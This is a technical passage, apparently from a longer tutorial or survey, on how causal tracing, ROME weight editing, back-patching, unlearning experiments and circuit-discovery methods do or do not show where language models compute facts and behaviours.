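Many language models use neurons with no sharp boundary between on and off, so the experimenter has to choose how far outside the natural range counts as unusual. A combination of activations can also be unnatural even when each neuron stays within its own range. The search should cover varied contexts, because a unit that is barely active on one set of prompts may matter on another. It should also include attention patterns, since the excess at "cherished" came almost entirely from attention.

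## What successful edits show about where a model does its work

A learned patch can change a model's answer through a pathway that the model does not use in an ordinary run. An edit to the model's weights can do the same, so if editing one layer changes the model's answer about a fact, that does not show that the model stores the fact in that layer.

### From tracing facts to editing them

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. Their version of causal tracing is a form of denoising. It corrupts the subject by adding random noise to its token vectors, rather than by using a second prompt, then restores clean states one at a time.

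Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model processes its last token.

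They tested this with a weight edit called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the second weight matrix *W* of an MLP layer as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector:

1. Find the key *k*, the layer's average internal activation at the subject's last token.
2. Search for a value *v* that makes the model give the new answer when the layer outputs it, with a penalty for changing other predictions about the subject.
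3. Change *W* so that *k* now returns *v*.

The last step has an exact solution:

*new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)*

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *v*, as required. The update disturbs other memories only slightly because it uses the matrix *C*, which summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text.

Meng and colleagues made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each meant to replace a true answer with a false one. The false answer outscored the true one on essentially every edited prompt and on 96.4% of paraphrases. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. This matched their tracing results, which they took as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But they also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit cannot show which of those layers held the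 original fact.

### Tracing effects and the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the lost probability tracing restored. They then used ROME to edit the fact at that layer and measured the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase.

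At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. If edits worked best where the model stores a fact, the correlation should be positive. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits to layers 4–9 could still change them.

Hase and colleagues also tried to predict edit success from the choice of layer and the tracing effect:

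| Predictor | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

However, ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Failures at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%.

Hase and colleagues largely answered the objection by testing four editing methods on five problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance in edit success. Much remained unexplained, but adding the tracing results never accounted for more than another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to force the right answer from the same kind of noisy input that tracing uses. Even on that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

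Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit to one layer can override information that other layers supply. They still think tracing is useful evidence of which representations carry a fact during a run, which is a different question from where an edit works best.

Newer tests support parts of both studies. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the strongest restoration effects at the subject's last token in Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, as Meng and colleagues did in GPT-2 XL. The layer where the effect peaks is less stable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris gave peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20.

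*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison on models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. The LLaDA result is compatible with Hase and colleagues, because the two curves can match across layers even if tracing cannot predict which layer is best for a particular fact. The Dream result shows that the curves don't always match. Some editing work, such as *Moir* (2026), still uses tracing to choose which layers to edit.

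### Why an optimised edit tests what a site can do

In the two-component network, B contributes less than a tenth of the output, and ablating it lowers the output only from 2.2 to 2.0. But an editor who can set B's output to any value can control the total completely. For example, setting B's output to −2 brings the total to 0 while P still writes 2.

ROME's second step searches for any value that produces the new answer, including values that the layer never writes in ordinary runs. If the search succeeds, editing the layer can control the answer, but the original answer may have come from somewhere else. If a thorough search fails, that is evidence that this type of edit to the layer cannot control the answer.

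Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how much a successful edit shows about where a model does its work. They edited Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, using an existing method for making its answers more truthful. The method trains a simple classifier on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads whose classifiers are most accurate. It edits each selected head by adding to its activations the difference between the head's average activations on true and false answers.

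With this edit, the selected heads did much better than randomly chosen sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Wang and Veitch then trained edits directly to make true answers more likely than false ones, restricting each edit to one set of heads. Edits to the selected heads now worked about as well as edits trained across all the heads, but edits to random heads often worked just as well. On its own, the first comparison would have seemed to confirm the location, but it tested only how well one simple edit suited each set of heads, not what the heads could do.

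Editing sixteen heads might give an editor a lot of freedom, so Wang and Veitch also trained edits on 24 random heads, one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the full training, and none of the five heads had high classifier accuracy. If five heads work equally well, truthfulness cannot be located only in one of them.

The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, and truthfulness may be unusually easy to change from many places. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers rather than the text it generates. Still, the result shows why control edits at random sites need to be optimised as thoroughly as edits at the proposed site.

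### Copying later states back to earlier layers

An intervention can also reveal an ability that the model doesn't use in an ordinary run. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify John Lennon before reaching Yoko Ono. They collected questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each step correctly on its own.

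To see when the model identifies the intermediate entity, here Lennon, researchers copied internal states into another prompt that leads the model to describe whatever entity a state represents. Lennon typically became readable in the early layers, at the end of "the performer of Imagine", and the final answer in later layers, at the end of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average for questions the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 for those it answered incorrectly.

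Biran and colleagues suggested that the model sometimes finishes the first step too late, when the remaining layers lack the knowledge for the second. They tested this with *back-patching*:

1. Run the question and store the state at one position in a later layer.
2. Run the same question again, and insert that state at the same position in an earlier layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the answer.

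The table gives the share of failed questions for which at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

| Model | Failed questions | Patch at the end of the first step | Patch at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

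A user could not obtain these accuracies, because the best pair of layers differs between questions and the experimenter identifies it by checking the answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so each question gets many chances. Comparing these success rates with those from the same number of unrelated patches would show how much of the success comes from repeated attempts.

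The successes show that the model's weights can produce the answer when an early layer receives a state it would not normally receive. The model failed these questions in the ordinary run, so the successes reveal latent capacity rather than a pathway the model used. They do not establish why the model failed. Back-patching gives early layers new information, but it also passes the state through some layers a second time, and the extra processing might explain the successes. The evidence on timing is also mixed, since the middle entity appeared later on failed questions in four of the six models but earlier in the other two.

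The proposed order of steps can reverse on longer questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions with up to four steps in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity became readable at the subject, at layer 5.6. Two-step questions did not show this reversal, so the finding limits how far the account of Biran and colleagues extends but does not contradict their original data. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers select among them. In both studies, being able to read an entity from a state does not prove that the model uses it.

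*Back Attention* (2025) applies a similar idea by training a mechanism that lets lower layers read states from higher ones. The mechanism improved accuracy on five datasets and four models. This is further evidence that access to higher-layer states can help, but the mechanism adds a connection that the original model lacks.

### When the aim is removal that lasts

An engineer who only wants to change the answer to a prompt may be able to edit any site that can override the old answer. Removing knowledge is harder, because a reworded question or further training may still recover the old information. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localisation helps with removal if it finds where the model looks up a fact, and not only the components with the largest effect on the output.

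They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by training the models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In one condition, they changed only the MLP layers that look up an athlete's sport. They found these layers by looking for where a classifier quickly becomes more accurate at predicting the sport from the model's activations. In other conditions, they changed the same number of parameters at sites chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching.

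Edits to the lookup layers carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where the models chose the new sport at least 40 percentage points more often than after any other kind of localised edit. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered about 20% of the removed knowledge after edits to the lookup layers, but up to 63% after edits at sites chosen by tracing.

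Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the steps. If an edit disrupts only the components that turn a stored fact into an answer, the fact remains in the residual stream, where other components can read it or retraining can repair the old route. Editing the lookup stops the fact from entering the stream. Classifier results fit this account, since classifiers could still read the original sport almost perfectly in early layers after tracing-based edits. That comparison somewhat favours the lookup layers, which were also selected using a classifier. The multiple-choice and retraining tests avoid this bias, but the retraining advantage comes from a single task, and on a broader set of facts retraining recovered almost nothing after any edit.

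Two later studies avoided the problem of locating knowledge by training it into known weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B facts about fictitious authors while updating only a random 10% of the vectors that their MLP layers can write. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those vectors or a different random 10%. With four removal methods, changing the vectors that had been trained did not give a significantly better balance between forgetting these facts and keeping others (every p-value was above 0.3).

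This is strong evidence against the idea that knowledge must be removed where it is stored. However, Lee and colleagues did not test whether retraining would bring the facts back, which is the test where Guo and colleagues found their main advantage.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of invented people in known weights of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then tested whether existing removal methods targeted those weights. The methods hardly distinguished them from other weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method scored 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although it suppressed the addresses well. A method given the true location scored 0.915.

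The researchers then trained the models on other people's details and asked for the removed ones up to 200 times. The method with the true location leaked the fewest email addresses, but the best existing method protected numerical details such as phone numbers equally well. The advantage might also come partly from the training objective, which differed from that of the methods it beat.

How easily a model forgets unwanted knowledge may also depend on how much that knowledge overlaps with the rest. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varies only the model, keeping the data and three removal algorithms fixed. With each algorithm, models that kept the unwanted knowledge more separate forgot it with less damage to the rest. Poor removal therefore doesn't prove that the engineer chose the wrong location.

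The evidence that localisation helps make the removal of knowledge last is promising but inconclusive. A cleaner test would apply the same training objective to the planted weights and to an equally large random set of weights, then retrain both models in the same way and compare how much knowledge returns.

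## Judging a circuit when several circuits reproduce the behaviour

The patches and edits described so far mostly test one site at a time. A circuit is a set of components or connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour. They usually test it for three properties. A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole model when everything outside it is removed, complete if the rest of the model cannot do the task without it, and minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary.

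Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use typical versions of these tests:

| Property | Computation | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Ablate everything outside the circuit, then compare the output with the ordinary run or count right answers | The circuit can do the task without the rest |
| Completeness, or necessity | Ablate the circuit, keep the rest and count right answers | The rest cannot do the task without the circuit |
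| Minimality | Divide the number of connections in the circuit by the number in the model | The circuit is small |

Wang and colleagues used a more demanding test of completeness for the indirect object circuit. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checked whether the two performed about equally well. A circuit that omits backup heads fails this test, because the removal lowers the full model's performance less than the circuit's.

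In the two-component network, P alone gives 91% of the ordinary output and B alone gives 73%, although B contributes little in the ordinary run. A faithfulness score therefore measures a circuit's capacity, since ablating the other components may change how the circuit behaves. The circuit containing only P is faithful but incomplete, because B still produces 1.6 when P is removed. Adding B makes the circuit complete, but mainly because of what B does in P's absence.

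To claim that a model uses a circuit, we need to compare what the circuit's components write when the circuit runs alone with what they write in the ordinary run. P writes 2 in both cases, whereas B writes 1.6 alone and 0.2 in the ordinary run.

### Removing every head from GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit interact with the model's other 118 heads. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference over the same 1,000 prompt pairs they used for their single-head scores.

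| | Circuit intact | Circuit ablated |
|---|---|---|
| **Other heads intact** | 0 | 4.75 |
| **Other heads ablated** | 1.44 | 3.68 |

On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, ablating every head did less damage than ablating only the circuit. The heads outside the circuit help while it is intact, since ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them too shrinks the drop in logit difference from 4.75 to 3.68, a change of 1.08 before rounding.

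The circuit's effect depends on the other heads in the same way. Ablating it costs 4.75 when they are present, but only 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24 when they are not. The interaction between the two groups is:

*3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 = −2.51*

The published figure, calculated before rounding, is −2.52. Like the interaction term for a single head, it belongs to both groups jointly.

The faithfulness test gives only the 1.44, and ablating the circuit gives only the 4.75. Neither number is the circuit's share of the model's ordinary output. The 4.75 includes 1.08 of harm that heads outside the circuit cause only after the circuit is ablated.

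### The same circuit under different replacements

A circuit's score also depends on what replaces the activations outside it. Under resample ablation, the parts outside the circuit still supply all the information that the clean and corrupted prompts share. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit has to reproduce the behaviour without that input.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ablation methods on a copying task. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. They found circuits in five Pythia models with ACDC, a search that deletes a connection if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. In the three largest models, the circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy under resample ablation but fell to near chance under zero ablation.

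Some evaluations also keep connections that the search did not select. If a circuit includes one connection from a head, the evaluation may keep every connection from that head. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of a small set of connections from about 12% to 97%, but the 97% was measured on a much larger circuit than the search found.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B by their effect under zero ablation on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect.

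The neurons' activations barely change from one question to the next, typically varying by about 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. The model needs this constant signal, but it shows no sign of carrying information about a particular capital. The random-neuron control could not reveal this, because it tests only whether the selected neurons matter more than others.

### Different circuits from one model

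Researchers can check every candidate circuit in a small network. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a small network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with all other parts removed. Of these, 85 had perfect accuracy, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit as a set of logic gates. Perfect accuracy is an easy standard here because two binary inputs give only four cases, but accuracy alone would give a researcher no reason to prefer one of these circuits to the other 84.

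Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in language models. They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a fifth condition with a natural mix. Three searches per condition in each of five models gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Someone who compared only one circuit from each band might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms, even though circuits from the same band differ almost as much.

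The circuits' performance does not support that conclusion. Connections found in only one band improved accuracy on the other bands too, and the gain was 81% to 97% as large as on their own band. Most of these connections did not reappear when the researchers repeated the search in the same band. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

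The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule, and the tests detected the difference in all six. The evidence on the copying task therefore favours one shared mechanism and an unstable search, although the tests could have missed very small differences or differences inside individual components.

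### Two indirect object circuits with little overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2, then searched for a different one by penalising reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each reached 100% accuracy under zero ablation. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both.

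Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active in the ordinary run, which they distinguish from having backups. But running a circuit on its own cannot show that it is active in the ordinary run. Their completeness test also raises a problem, because ablating the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. If the second circuit were an independent route, it should still work, unless other parts of the model interfere.

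Circuits found by repeated searches seem to get most of their accuracy from the few connections they share. Twenty circuits had just 11 connections in common, but those 11 were enough for over 90% accuracy. Three of the 11 gave 86.7% by themselves, and deleting these three from the 20 circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%. Two circuits can therefore share few connections and still both depend on those few.

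Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even this core is not essential. They searched for circuits separately on prompts where the right name comes first and prompts where it comes second, and found accurate circuits without the three connections. But splitting the prompts changes the task, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can copy the first name without detecting which name repeats.

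They also offer a theorem, which makes three assumptions:

- Ablating a connection only removes what it adds, and the model has no normalisation.
- The effects of the remaining connections on the logits add up, apart from a small error.
- The full model prefers its answer by some minimum margin, and each circuit's logits stay within less than half that margin of the full model's.

Under these assumptions, two circuits with little overlap give the same answers as the full model if the contributions of their connections add up to nearly the same total on every prompt. For example, the connections in one circuit might contribute 1 and 4, and those in the other 2 and 3, for a total of 5 in each.

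To show when such pairs must exist, the proof sorts the possible totals into bins of width *δ*:

*number of bins ≤ (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ*

Here *s* is the number of connections kept, *B* is the largest contribution any of them can make, and *D* is the number of prompts times the number of output values. If circuits far outnumber bins, some bin must contain two circuits with little overlap.

However, two circuits in the same bin match each other but may not match the full model. The match with the full model comes from the proof's third assumption. The counting argument also weakens quickly as prompts are added. In the proof's version of GPT-2 small, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers give 156 removable parts, and so at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The bound on the number of bins at least doubles with each prompt, so with 156 or more prompts the argument no longer guarantees that two circuits share a bin. The experiments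 divide the model more finely, into about 32,500 connections, which allows more prompts, but they are still the main evidence for non-uniqueness.

### What the differences can mean

Two circuits for the same task can differ for several reasons, and each calls for a different test.

| Reason | Test |
|---|---|
| The model has separate routes | Ablate each circuit in the full model, then both. With separate routes, the joint loss is much larger than the sum of the separate losses. |
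| The search chose arbitrarily among interchangeable connections | Repeat the search with new prompts or a different search order, and test each circuit on the other's prompts. |
| The circuits describe one computation in different detail | Compare which components they include and what those components write, as well as their connections. |

The Pythia results mainly fit the second row. The many interpretations of each XOR circuit fit the third row, because they label the same parts differently. The two GPT-2 circuits overlap much more in components than in connections, so they differ partly in how they connect the same heads and MLP layers.

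Redundancy and an unstable search often occur together. For example, a greedy search keeps only one of the two inputs to an OR gate. Chen, Jin and colleagues got different ACDC circuits just by changing the order in which the search tested the heads within a layer.

Finding two separate groups that each change the answer does not establish separate routes either. Yavuz studied two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step made three small models prefer the intermediate answer (here "Simba") to the right one ("Scar") in 28 of 32 combinations of model and question.

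Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and stronger preferences after seeing some of the data. Still, a simple explanation for the pattern is that a weak preference takes less to reverse. Two separate subsets may each be able to reverse it even if the model has only one mechanism for producing the answer.

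### Circuits that a search assembles

The searches that found the two GPT-2 circuits learn a *mask* that determines which connections stay on. Training adjusts a score for each connection so that the masked model answers correctly with few connections. That goal does not require the remaining components to behave as they do in the ordinary run.

For example, the three-connection circuit for the indirect object task runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head L10H7, and then to the output. L10H7 is one of the negative name movers, which normally suppress "Mary".

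The circuit probably works by counting names. With nothing feeding its queries or keys, L10H7 should attend equally to every token. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head suppresses "John" more and "Mary" scores higher. If this is right, the circuit gets the answer from a head that normally suppresses it, by a method the full model does not use.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found a similar problem after dividing the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into thousands of small parts. After "The princess lost", the full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. A learned mask kept only six parts and raised the probability to 0.895. An optimiser then turned the other parts partly or fully back on in the most damaging combination, and the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce "her", but they leave out the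 computation that suppresses other predictions.

Several controls can help detect an assembled circuit, though they test different things:

- **Random circuits of the same size.** Each of the 75 Pythia circuits outperformed 100 random sets of connections. This shows that the search found something better than chance, but not that the model uses it. The random sets did not have to form connected paths, which also made them easier to beat.
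- **Untrained networks.** If the same search finds an equally good circuit in a network with random weights, its success says little about what training produced. This is a useful check because, as the search for a name-position direction showed, an optimiser can find an effective intervention even in a random MLP layer.
- **New prompts.** These can reveal a mask that fits only the prompts used to train it. They cannot rule out an unused route that works generally. The six-part circuit also predicted "her" after "The lady lost".
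- **Agreement with the ordinary run.** A circuit should reproduce the full model's probabilities and mistakes, and its components should attend to and write much the same things as usual. The six-part circuit's higher probability was already a warning, and L10H7's attention would expose the three-connection circuit.

Chen, Jin and colleagues tested Edge Pruning, which also learns a mask. When they trained it only to get the right answer on the indirect object task, the two least similar circuits from different random starts shared 6.4% of their combined connections. When they trained it to match the full model's probabilities for every token, the two least similar shared 34%. Matching more of the output narrowed the choice of circuits but did not produce a unique one.

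### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

Braun and colleagues propose a stricter standard than the usual faithfulness test, in which the experimenter removes everything outside the circuit at once. Their standard requires the output to stay nearly the same when the experimenter removes any combination of unneeded parts, wholly or partly.

If one component writes *u* and another writes −*u*, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so the usual test can leave both out of the circuit. The stricter test counts both as needed, because removing either one alone changes the output.

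The method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, splits each weight matrix into simple parts that add up to the original, apart from a small remainder. A second network estimates how much each part matters at each token, from 0 to 1. During training, a part with importance *g* can have any strength from *g* to 1, so a fully needed part stays at 1 and an unneeded part can have any strength from 0 to 1. There are too many combinations of strengths to test them all, so training uses random ones and others that an optimiser finds by trying to do as much damage as possible.

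For the princess prompt, this approach kept 150 parts instead of six. With the other parts in damaging combinations, the probability of "her" was 0.443, much closer to the full model's 0.586.

A second example gives more direct evidence that the stricter test reflects the full model. After "< u , v", the full model predicts a closing ">" with probability 0.547. Removing the parts through which attention layer 1 (counting from zero) writes at the last position lowers this to 0.015. When the mask was applied in the usual way, removing those parts from the circuit left the probability near 1. Under damaging combinations, the same removal lowered it to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

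The stricter standard makes explanations longer, with an average of 205 active parts at each token. It also makes the decomposition less accurate than the original model. With random partial removals, prediction loss rises from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model reached after about 27% of its training.

Nor does the decomposition fully meet its own standard. The optimiser keeps finding worse combinations when it has more steps to search:

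| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Braun and colleagues do not think resistance to every possible removal is necessarily desirable. An optimiser can combine small amounts of noise from unused parts until the output changes, which could make a reasonable explanation fail. They suggest requiring resistance only to the removals researchers are likely to make in practice, but they have no precise rule for how much is enough.

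A circuit can preserve the output perfectly when the rest of the network is changed, even if the network doesn't ordinarily use that circuit. In the earlier example, B is a perfect backup for P, so *B = max(0, s − P)*. If we keep B, we can reduce P by any amount and the output stays at 2. B therefore passes the stricter test as a one-component circuit, although it writes 0 in the ordinary run. P also passes, so we need their ordinary activations to tell which of them the network uses.
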